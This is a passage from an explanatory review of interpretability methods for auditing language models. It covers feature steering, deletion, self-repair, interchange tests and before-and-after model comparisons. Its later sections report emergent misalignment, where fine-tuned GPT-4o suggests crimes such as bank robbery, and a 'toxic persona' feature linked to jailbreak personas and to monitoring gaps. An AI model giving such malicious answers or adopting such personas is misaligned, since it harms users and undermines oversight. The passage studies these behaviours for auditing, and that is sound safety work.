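Steering may sometimes fail because a feature is mislabelled. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, found that interventions succeeded inconsistently across features and models. For simple, concrete topics, editing through the logit lens outperformed editing SAE features, probably in part because labelling pipelines often give features the wrong label. If an auditor amplifies a "Paris" feature and the model doesn't mention Paris, the model may not use the feature, or the feature may do something its label doesn't describe.

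### One feature with many effects

Although deleting a feature always removes the same direction, the later layers process that change together with the rest of the prompt, so its effect on the output can differ from one prompt to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* introduces Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to measure how much it differs. The method deletes one feature in up to 64 contexts and treats each effect Δ as a vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. Its simplest statistic is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts:

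C = mean of cos(Δ⁽ʲ⁾, Δ⁽ᵏ⁾) for j ≠ k

If C is close to 1, deleting the feature pushes the output in the same direction every time. A low C can mean that the effects are unrelated, that they fall into a few groups, or that they lie on opposite sides of one axis. Further statistics distinguish these cases.

The researchers applied the method to three dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. One set of 239 features came from tasks that required an operation on the prompt, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copying the word that followed it. Only three of these features had effects in a single consistent direction, and another three had effects confined to a small set of directions. The effects of 74 were diffuse, and 159 fitted none of the method's categories. Other features came from a task about which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 with enough data, about a fifth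 showed some low-dimensional structure, but only 25 had effects in a single consistent direction.

The result for copying makes sense because a feature that helps the model copy has to promote "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. It can perform the same function every time without favouring any particular word. Many features were unclassified, so it is hard to say how common each pattern is, and the researchers caution that other layers and larger models may differ.

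An auditor who averages effects over prompts can miss a feature that matters. Suppose that deleting a feature lowers the logit of a suspect answer by 2 on half of the prompts and raises it by 2 on the other half. The average effect is zero, even though the deletion had a large effect on every prompt. The features for transgressive actions in Claude Mythos Preview could produce this result, because their influence changed sign with the context. Averaging the absolute values of the effects would reveal the feature's influence.

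### Features whose deletion does matter

Features often do affect a model's output. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested features that respond to a single word. Deleting such a feature should lower the logit of that word. They subtracted each feature from the original activation wherever it fired in 4,096 passages of web text. For comparison, they deleted other features from the same dictionary that fired about as strongly. Across seven sets of dictionaries for five models, deleting the single-word features lowered the matching word's logit significantly more than deleting the comparison features did in 178 of 208 layers.

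Many of the effects were small. In Gemma 2 2B, with the GemmaScope dictionaries, the average drop in the word's logit was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 0.262 reduces the word's odds by about 23%. In one breakdown of 26,594 features, half were for nouns other than names. Deleting the feature changed the logit by more than 0.1 for only 13% of these, compared with 58% of the features for numbers. A significant result for a layer thus shows that its single-word features matter as a group, but many of them may make almost no difference individually.

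Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, report larger effects for features chosen from the weights. They looked for features whose directions, when projected onto the vocabulary, point to a tight group of related tokens. About a quarter of the features in the Gemma dictionaries do. In 16 tests on layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they deleted 100 of these features per layer. The logit of the linked token changed more than for a matched control in 88–100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02–0.13 for the controls. Each test used the prompt on which the feature fired most strongly, so the typical effect on ordinary text is probably smaller.

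Liu and Deng also identified features that seemed likely to influence which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to. Deleting these features changed the attention pattern far more than deleting matched controls, by a median factor of at least 43 for features that affect what a token attends to and at least 9 for features that affect which tokens receive attention. Such features can have this effect without being linked to any recognisable word, so a test that tracks only words would miss them.

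Whether a feature matters also depends on the dictionary it comes from. Cho and colleagues compared two families of dictionaries on Gemma 3 1B and found significant effects in 9 of 26 layers with GemmaScope and 18 of 25 with BatchTopK. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly every layer showed significant effects with both. They also matched 627 features that represented the same word in the two families. The BatchTopK features had a clearly greater effect on logit-lens readouts from later layers and a slightly greater one on the word's rank.

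Deleting a feature from LlamaScope, a third family of dictionaries, left the word at roughly its previous rank 96–98% of the time, compared with 62–71% for GemmaScope on the two Gemma 2 models. The abstract presents this as a difference between dictionaries on the same model, but the experiments used LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model, so differences between the models may account for some of the gap. The ranks also come from a logit lens at the layer of the deletion. They show that the word was still readable from the rest of the activation, but they don't include the effect of the deletion on later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting the feature still lowered the word's final logit for 88% of the LlamaScope features.

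*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* provides a cleaner comparison because its three dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model. The nine features whose joint deletion cut accuracy to 18.4% came from one dictionary. Deleting the 25 features that the researchers selected for the same task in another dictionary left accuracy at 76.5%. An auditor using that second dictionary might reasonably have concluded that the model depended little on the 25 features.

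### When deletion misses a feature

Deleting a feature can change nothing even when the feature carries information that the model needs. Suppose that the strength of a behaviour depends on two features:

y = max(a, b)

On suspect prompts a = 3 and b = 3, so y = max(3, 3) = 3. Deleting only a leaves max(0, 3) = 3, and deleting only b leaves max(3, 0) = 3, so each feature appears unused when tested alone. Deleting both gives max(0, 0) = 0, and the behaviour disappears. The single deletions correctly show that the model can do without either feature as long as the other remains, but an auditor who ruled out both would have discarded the entire explanation.

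In this example the substitute is already active. In a real network, later components may also change their behavior when something is missing, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 prompts that asked for facts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer if nothing else changes. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the experimenter replaces the layer's output with its output on another prompt and lets the later layers respond.

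McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though removal also deprives later layers of its output. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. They warn against treating a component as unimportant because removing it has little effect.

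Rushing and Nanda found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation amplifying the remaining signal. They concluded that self-repair probably had no single explanation.

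Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that seem to compensate for a deletion were active all along, offsetting part of the deleted component's effect. Suppose that one component adds 3 to a logit and a later one subtracts 70% of whatever the first adds, or 2.1, leaving a net contribution of 0.9. Deleting the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.9 instead of 3. The difference of 2.1 looks like repair by the model, although no backup has switched on.

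They tested this idea on four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons step by step and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right answer. A backup that switches on in an emergency should stay flat until the signal falls below some level and then rise. A standing counterweight should follow a straight line:

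E = c + γλ

Here E is the unit's contribution, λ is the dose, c is a constant and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well, though other smooth curves might fit too. The units came from a list chosen for their links to words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical.

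If a counterweight explains the small effect of a deletion, that effect fairly measures the component's net contribution to the behaviour, but if a backup explains it, the effect understates how much the component was doing. A model may contain both. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten of the heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from the text, one after another. The suppression that had counteracted those heads fell almost to zero, while the net response of the backup heads grew.

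These studies removed layers, heads, neurons or similar directions, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether the same happens for features. An auditor can look for substitutes by deleting features in combination. Testing every pair would take a lot of computation, since a prompt on which 50 features fire has 1,225 pairs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a procedure for model components that takes less computation. The procedure removes a chosen set first and then measures how much the effect of deleting each remaining component grows. The paper shows that deleting one component at a time from the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. On the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small, the procedure found the backup heads that earlier researchers had documented.

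For y = max(a, b), an auditor who suspects a would delete it first. The effect of deleting b then grows from 0 to 3, while the effect of deleting an irrelevant feature stays at 0. This search takes one extra run for each remaining feature instead of one for each pair. But if y = max(a, b, c) and c also had the value 3, deleting b after a would still change nothing. The auditor would have to delete two of the three features before deleting the last one changed y.

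## Evidence from swapping in values the model produces itself

When auditors steer or delete a feature, they may give it a value that the model never produces in normal use. An interchange uses a value that the model produced itself. The experimenter runs the model on one input, records the feature's value, and copies it into a run on another input. If only the first input normally produces the suspect behaviour, and the feature is sufficient for it, the behaviour should appear in the second run too.

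An interchange is therefore a stricter test than steering. Its effect can also be compared with the difference in behaviour between the two unedited inputs, which shows how large a complete effect would be. Steering has no such reference point, and its effect at one strength is a poor guide to its effect at another. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* steered features by one, two and four standard deviations and measured how far the model's preference between answers shifted. The shift grew at each step in 51.8% of 8,256 cases, compared with 46.6% for randomly chosen features.

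### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li turn the interchange into measures of sufficiency and use. Let c₁ be an input on which the behaviour is common, and c₀ a matched input on which it is rarer. The feature's natural values on them are Z₁ and Z₀. Y(c, z) is the behaviour on input c when the experimenter sets the feature to z, and E is an average over many such pairs. The natural contrast is then

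Δ = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

Installation copies Z₁ into the run on c₀, and removal copies Z₀ into the run on c₁. Each has a strength, expressed as a fraction of the natural contrast:

ρ_install = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

ρ_remove = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

Installation measures sufficiency and removal measures use. Downstream rescue is another measure of use. The experimenter edits an earlier part of the network on c₁ so that both the feature and the behaviour change, then restores the feature's natural value further on while leaving the earlier edit in place. If Y_U is the behaviour after the earlier edit and Y_R the behaviour after the restoration, then

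ρ_rescue = E[Y_R − Y_U] / E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U]

If the earlier edit lowers the behaviour from 10 to 4 and the restoration raises it to 7, the rescue strength is 3/6, or 0.5.

Che and Li take the larger of removal and rescue as the strength of use, because either can miss a feature that the other detects. Suppose again that two features, a and b, are both 3 on suspect prompts and 0 on neutral ones, and that the earlier edit sets both to 0. The table shows the results for feature a when either feature is enough for the behaviour (the maximum) and when the behaviour needs both (the minimum):

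| | y = max(a, b) | y = min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | 1 | 0 |
| Removal | 0 | 1 |
| Rescue | 1 | 0 |

An auditor would dismiss *a* in the first case after trying only removal, and in the second after trying only installation.

### Features for known and unknown names

The most thoroughly tested example concerns questions about people and things that a model knows nothing about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They compared how often each dictionary feature fired on the last token of known and unknown names, and picked the features that best separated the two groups across all four kinds of entity.

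One of the chosen features fires on unknown names, such as the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", and the other on known names, such as "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine". The dictionaries came from the base model, but Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on the version fine-tuned for chat, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks the information.

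With the unknown-entity direction added at about twice the length of the residual stream vector, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities and also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-entity feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

Other results suggest that the unknown-entity feature may work by reducing attention to the entity's name. Some later attention heads retrieve facts about an entity by attending to its name, and they attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Steering with the feature reduced this attention even when the name was known. Ferrando and colleagues also altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply, which is evidence that the model uses this direction when it refuses, as well as that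 changing the direction can control refusals.

### The same features at natural values

The unknown-entity feature is the one mentioned earlier that steering pushes far beyond its natural range. Che and Li added the feature's direction with a strength of 400, the lower end of the published range. Given the dictionary's weights, each unit of strength raises the encoder's reading by about 0.28, so the edit adds about 113 to a median reading of 4.8.

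Che and Li first confirmed the published findings. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown names with an AUC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity feature with an AUC of 0.745. They counted a response as an abstention if it gave no substantive answer because the model expressed uncertainty, said it could not answer, declined, or rejected the question's premise. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention from 33.0% to 79.0%. Under the original study's keyword rule, the second figure would have been 92.3%, so the scoring method matters, but the effect is large on either measure.

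They then set the unknown-entity feature to fixed values on another 400 questions about unknown entities, editing only the last token of the name:

| Value of the feature | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the 95th percentile of natural values | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value reached by steering | 49.0% |

The value within the natural range added 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). The extreme value added 12 points, about a quarter of the 46 points added by the published steering, which reached the same value but also edited the tokens after the name. The published effect therefore seems to have depended on both an unnatural value and editing many tokens.

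For the interchange, Che and Li matched 148 questions about known entities with 148 of the same type about unknown ones. The model abstained on 45 of the former and 86 of the latter, a natural contrast of 27.7 points. Swapping the features' values transferred little of it (95% intervals in brackets):

| Feature | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) |
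| Known-entity | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) |

All four intervals include zero, so either feature may have no effect here. But the intervals are wide enough that the known-entity feature could account for more than a third of the contrast. The experiment does rule out either feature accounting for most of the contrast at this token. The method also favored the unknown-entity feature, because Che and Li had to change the residual stream about 3.5 times as much as the feature's own contribution would have changed it to make the encoder read the copied value.

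A separate, more precise test of the known-entity feature used 500 pairs of questions that refer to the same thing by a common name and a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game. The common name usually activates the feature more strongly, and using it raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the entire residual stream vector from the common-name run into the rare-name run, at the same layer and token, raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6. The information that helped the model was therefore present at that layer and token, but this feature did not carry it.

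Che and Li also checked that their method could detect an effect at values the model produces itself. They fitted a direction that separates prompts telling the model to refuse from prompts telling it to answer. Setting this direction to its average for refusal prompts, at one layer and token, raised refusals by 29 points. Setting it to its average for answer prompts there lowered refusals by only 6 points, whereas removing the direction at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

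This last comparison helps reconcile the studies. Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction everywhere when they altered the weights, while Che and Li edited it in only one place. The model may use the direction at other layers or tokens even though its value at the end of the name explains little. Removing a direction everywhere also removes any other information the model stores along it, so the fall in refusals doesn't show that this feature was responsible.

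### Two more audits of entity features

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tested the same chat model on questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?". They found a feature at layer 22 that fired on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones. Amplifying it by up to 50 times produced no additional refusals, and the model answered two fewer questions about real entities correctly. Unlike the feature that Ferrando and colleagues found, this one does not even control refusals.

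Other detectors were little better at controlling the model's behaviour. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated invented entities from real ones perfectly. The difference between the two groups' average activations also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. A direction that Galeone and colleagues built by contrasting the output weights of typical opening words, such as "Unfortunately" and "The", did reduce fabrication, from about 70% to 40%.

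One behaviour in the same study did respond to swapping. When asked for output in the JSON data format, the model always put its answer inside code-block marks unless the prompt told it not to. Galeone and colleagues copied the residual stream at layers 20 to 25 from a run without the marks into a run with them, and the marks disappeared in all ten trials. A single direction could be used both to detect the marks and to remove them. Removing them took a push of only 0.6% of the activation's length, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

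An auditor can't rely on the angle between directions to predict such differences, so measuring it can't replace an intervention. The invented-entity detector built from opening words lay about 83° from the direction for refusal, which seems to explain why it controlled refusals poorly. But Galeone and colleagues found that a detector for the formatting marks, built independently from activations, was also nearly perpendicular to the direction that controlled the marks.

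Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search on a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.814, but steering it did not make the model better at refusing when it lacked the answer. Deleting 200 features together had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than deleting random sets of the same size. On its own, this statistical result would have suggested that the features regulate the model's refusals. But a check of the answers showed that the deletion had made the model fabricate more, with wrong answers about known entities rising from 62% to 77% and correct answers falling from 8% to none. The comparison with random sets showed that the features affect the model's behavior, but did not identify what they do.

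### A set of features that passes

Che and Li also applied their tests to features for subject–verb agreement, which makes a model continue "The nurse" with "is" and "The nurses" with "are". Marks and colleagues had already identified features involved in this choice in Pythia-70M, a very small model. Che and Li tested 147 of them, from six places in the residual stream, as a single set. The original test sentences reused the nouns used to identify the features, so Che and Li wrote 232 new pairs of singular and plural prompts.

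They measured the logit of the singular verb minus the logit of the plural verb, with these average results:

| Run | Singular minus plural logit |
|---|---|
| Plural prompt, unedited | −3.21 |
| Plural prompt with singular values installed | 3.71 |
| Singular prompt, unedited | 4.10 |
| Singular prompt with plural values installed | −2.85 |

The natural contrast is 7.32. Installation recovered (3.71 + 3.21) / 7.32 of it and removal eliminated (4.10 + 2.85) / 7.32, both about 0.95. In the rescue, editing features at the input lowered the score on singular prompts from 4.10 to 2.89, and restoring the set raised it to 3.95, a strength of 0.88. Random sets with the same number of features and similar firing rates moved the score by at most 0.65. These results are strong evidence that the set is sufficient and that the model uses it, but they don't show how much each of the 147 features contributes.

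The result still depends on how the experimenter writes the values into the model. The figures above come from adding the difference in each feature's value along its decoder direction. Running the encoder on the edited activation doesn't return exactly the intended values, because the decoder directions overlap. Che and Li therefore tried a second method, which searches for a change to the residual stream that makes the encoder return the intended values almost exactly. With this method, removal stayed high at 0.98, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56.

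So the method that matched the feature values better reproduced the behaviour less well. Later layers read the residual stream, not the encoder's output, so an edit can produce the intended feature values while changing the stream in an unnatural way. If an auditor reports a single strength for a feature, that number also depends on the method used to write the feature into the stream.

### When sufficiency and use come apart

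The weak results for the entity features might mean that the model doesn't use information about familiarity at that token, or only that those dictionary features don't capture it. To find out, Che and Li took the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities at the last token of the name and swapped values along that direction. They did this in Gemma 2 2B, on the same 148 pairs, and in Llama 3.1 8B, on 400 pairs.

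| Direction | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |

In Gemma, removing the direction eliminated 61% of the contrast, while removing the unknown-entity feature at the same layer and token had eliminated 7%. The contrast does depend on information at that layer and token, but the dictionary feature carries little of that information.

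The two models also show opposite patterns. In Llama, installing the direction's value for unknown entities raised abstention on known ones from 120 to 280 of the 400 questions, close to the 299 for actual unknown entities. But removing that value from unknown entities lowered abstention only to 287. This resembles the example with a maximum, in which another feature can produce the same effect, though self-repair could also explain it. If redundancy were the only cause, the rescue should have been strong, but Llama's was weak. The earlier edit, which lowered abstention by 50 questions, may have acted partly through a route that bypasses the direction.

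Gemma resembles the example with a minimum, where the behaviour also needs something else. An auditor who suppressed the direction at that token would barely change Llama's abstentions, although a monitor based on the direction might work well. In Gemma, suppressing it would have a substantial effect, but a high value wouldn't reliably cause an abstention.

### How a natural value can have an unnatural effect

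An interchange keeps the copied value within the natural range, but the rest of the activation stays as it was, and the combination may be one that no input produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can make a swap succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. Their example is a tiny network that takes a number x, computes three internal values, and returns y:

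(p, q, r) = (x, 0, x)

y = r + 2q

The network copies x to the output through r. The value p also tracks x perfectly, but the output does not depend on it. The value q is always 0 in normal use, so it has no effect there, but changing it would affect the output.

To copy a value along a direction v of length 1, from activation h′ into activation h, the experimenter computes

h_new = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

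Take h from the input x = −1 and h′ from x = 1, so that h = (−1, 0, −1) and h′ = (1, 0, 1). Let v point equally along p and q, which makes it (1, 1, 0)/√2. The values along v are −1/√2 and 1/√2, and their difference is √2. The formula therefore adds √2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2, or (1, 1, 0), and gives

h_new = (0, 1, −1)

y = −1 + 2 × 1 = 1

The output flips from −1 to 1, as if the input had changed. Copying p alone gives (1, 0, −1), which leaves y at −1. Copying q alone changes nothing, because q is 0 on both inputs, and copying p and q together also leaves y at −1. The swap along v flips the output because p differs between the inputs and the swap turns half of that difference into a change in q. This sets q to 1, a value that the network never produces.

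### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. To answer correctly, the model uses a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers trained a direction until copying values along it changed the model's answer as desired. They did this in the hidden units of a feed-forward layer that earlier research had found to play almost no part in the task, and separately in the residual stream just after that layer.

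A feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least three quarters of its hidden dimensions therefore have no effect on the rest of the model, so it is easy to find something that can serve as p. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues treated a part of the direction as ignored if the three heads that mainly copy the answer could not read it. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference disappeared on average.

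| What they copied | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The ignored part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the feed-forward layer, copying the activation along one direction had a large effect, even though copying the entire activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of that effect also disappeared after removing the part of the direction that has no effect by itself. The residual stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the feed-forward layer after replacing its weights with random numbers, so the search can evidently succeed in a layer that has learned nothing.

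Dictionary features should be less prone to this problem than trained directions, because SAE training doesn't select for features that affect behaviour. This advantage shrinks if an auditor tries thousands of features and keeps the one whose swap changes the behaviour most, because the auditor is then selecting for an effect on behaviour.

### Whether "illusion" is the right word

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept much of the evidence but reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the method for training directions. They think the results reflect how networks spread information over many units, which a good method should reveal. In their view, natural inputs will usually cause some variation along dimensions that later layers ignore, so a direction isn't false just because later layers ignore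 part of it.

They support this with the tiny network, where the faithful direction is r, or (0, 0, 1). Since y = r + 2q, changes perpendicular to (0, 2, 1) don't affect the output. Removing the part of r's direction that has no effect leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues copy values using this shorter vector, y rises by only 0.4 instead of 2, so the faithful direction keeps 20% of its effect and fails the test meant to expose illusions.

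The 20% depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. The copying formula requires a vector of length 1, and when the remaining vector is rescaled to that length, it flips y completely and r passes. But the remaining part of the misleading direction also flips y completely when rescaled, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, more than r does. So in this network, the test doesn't distinguish the two directions correctly with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the distinction in the example is artificial, because rotating the three internal values can make the misleading direction take the place of r. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream.

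The other objections concern the experiments on language models. The 46.7% effect in GPT-2 changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as an effect of about 50%. The original paper defends its measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so one can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues also criticise a further experiment on factual recall, in which each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Such training may find a direction that only produces one particular answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the GPT-2 experiment, which was tested on new names and sentence templates.

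The disagreement is now mostly about interpretation. Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 search and likewise found the signal in the residual stream, where swaps changed the answer as predicted 70% of the time, and hardly any in the feed-forward layer, where they did so 4% of the time. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The published abstract attributes the illusions to naive ways of intervening on directions, which leaves open the possibility that careful interventions could avoid them.

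Che and Li made their swaps in the residual stream, where the problem is less likely because everything that earlier layers pass on at a token goes through it. They still caution that setting one feature to a natural value can make the activation as a whole unnatural. A successful installation is therefore stronger evidence when copying the entire activation at the same place also transfers the behaviour, as it did for the names of video games.

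### Attention heads that matter but do not transfer

A swap can also succeed because it copies more information than the auditor intended. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this with attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Quirke looked for heads the model needed for one kind of question, checked whether a classifier could read the task from them, and tested whether restoring a deleted head's output repaired the damage. Many published claims about a component's role rest on these kinds of evidence. The final test copied a head's output into a prompt that asked for a different operation.

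One group of five heads in Qwen2.5-7B looked like a good candidate for representing operations on clock times. Deleting the group lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on questions about times, and by at most 0.486 on other kinds. Restoring the leading head's output on the question's tokens reversed 82% of the effect of deleting it. Quirke then copied that head's output from a question that added times into one that subtracted them. The log-probability of the answer to the addition question rose by 1.209, which on its own might suggest that copying the output had transferred the operation of addition.

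The control showed that the head was carrying general information about the prompt rather than the operation. When Quirke copied the head's output from a question with the same operation as the target, the log-probability rose by 1.338, more than before. An audit for deception could make the same mistake when it copies a value from a deceptive transcript into an honest one. If a value from a different honest transcript changes the output as much, the swap gives no evidence about deception.

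In eight of the representative cases that Quirke reports, restoring the output on the question's tokens repaired at least 70% of the damage. Copying did not transfer the operation cleanly in any of the eight. In some, it had almost no effect or moved the answer the wrong way, and in others the controls moved the answer just as much.

The models may still have a transferable representation of the operation despite these failures. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and Quirke tested only attention heads. The method may also miss a representation that does transfer. In a check on Qwen, adding a vector known to represent a task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. The prompts in the transfer tests named an operation, so their wording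 may have overridden a copied state that would have worked under other prompts.

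## Evidence from comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Auditors of a fine-tuned model often have a copy from before the fine-tuning. If the suspect behaviour appeared only after fine-tuning, its cause should be among the things that changed, so comparing the two copies can narrow a search from millions of features to a few hundred. Researchers call this comparison "model diffing".

### Ranking features by how much they change

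Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, describe a procedure that several later studies follow. It uses one SAE for both models, trained before the fine-tuning:

1. Run both models on prompts that bring out the suspect behaviour, and average each feature's firing strength over the tokens.
2. Rank the features by how much the average rose: change = mean strength after − mean strength before.
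3. Steer with the features at the top of the ranking. Keep those that bring out the behaviour in the original model when strengthened, and reduce it in the fine-tuned model when weakened.
4. Work out what the remaining features respond to.

The ranking alone is evidence only that a feature is associated with the fine-tuning. Training a model on bad medical advice will change its features for medicine, giving advice and conversation layout, and most of these changes may be unrelated to the harm. In the earlier formula, y = a + max(0, b − 5), suppose fine-tuning raises a from 0 to 1 and b from 0 to 4. Feature b changes more, so it ranks first, but it stays below 5, and the behaviour, y = 1, comes entirely from a.

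Steering b up to 10 in the original model would still produce the behaviour, so an auditor who did only that half of step 3 would keep the wrong feature. The other half, lowering b from 4 to 0 in the fine-tuned model, would reveal the mistake because y stays at 1.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used the procedure to study emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had found that a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues reproduced this in GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of incorrect advice in each of several fields. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, the model was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

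Their dictionary had 2.1 million features for a middle layer of GPT-4o. They ranked these by average increase across nine misaligned models on 44 test prompts, then steered with the top 1,000 at a fixed strength. For the 40 with the most effect, they looked for the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to at most 10%. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment.

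The strongest of the ten features, which they named "toxic persona", fires on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to bypass a chatbot's safeguards by giving it a transgressive character. Several of the others respond to sarcasm or satire. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to imitate many such characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones that would give it, along with their other behaviour. Their evidence is that steering the original model with the toxic persona feature made it better at predicting every one of the incorrect-advice datasets, so strengthening the feature would reduce the training loss.

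The ranking was useful, but it did not put the most effective features at the top. Of the ten most effective, the toxic persona feature ranked highest, in tenth place. None of the other nine was in the top 30, and six were below 200th place. The order also depends on the text used for the ranking. When Wang and colleagues ranked features on the fine-tuning examples instead of the test prompts, the toxic persona feature fell to 58th and two of the ten dropped out of the top 1,000.

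There is strong evidence that the toxic persona feature is associated with misalignment and can be used to control it. The rise in its activation after fine-tuning separated misaligned from aligned models without error, and steering with it could increase or decrease misalignment. Weakening the feature in a misaligned model comes closer to testing whether the model uses it, but negative steering can push the activation well past the point where the feature is absent.

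As a monitor, the feature detected some misalignment early but missed other cases. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the test prompts revealed any misalignment. But it barely rose in models fine-tuned on human-written data, even though some of these models gave misaligned and rather incoherent answers. Wang and colleagues think those answers have a different origin. They also describe their study as a fairly easy audit, because they already knew the behaviour, could elicit it readily, and were comparing models separated by short, narrow training.

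Features that become weaker can matter too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the 1,000 features whose firing fell most. The feature with the largest drop fires most strongly at the start of an assistant's reply. Strengthening it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. No other feature re-aligned the models as well. But many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little bad behaviour when weakened in the original model. An auditor who tested only whether a feature could cause misalignment would have missed them.

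### How often a large change matters

*Persona Features* selected features for their effectiveness, so it does not show how many features with large changes are ineffective. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) provide a better estimate for open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same field, to largely cancel out changes due to the subject matter. Even so, most of the 200 features with the largest increases concerned things like prompt structure, particular tokens or conversation layout.

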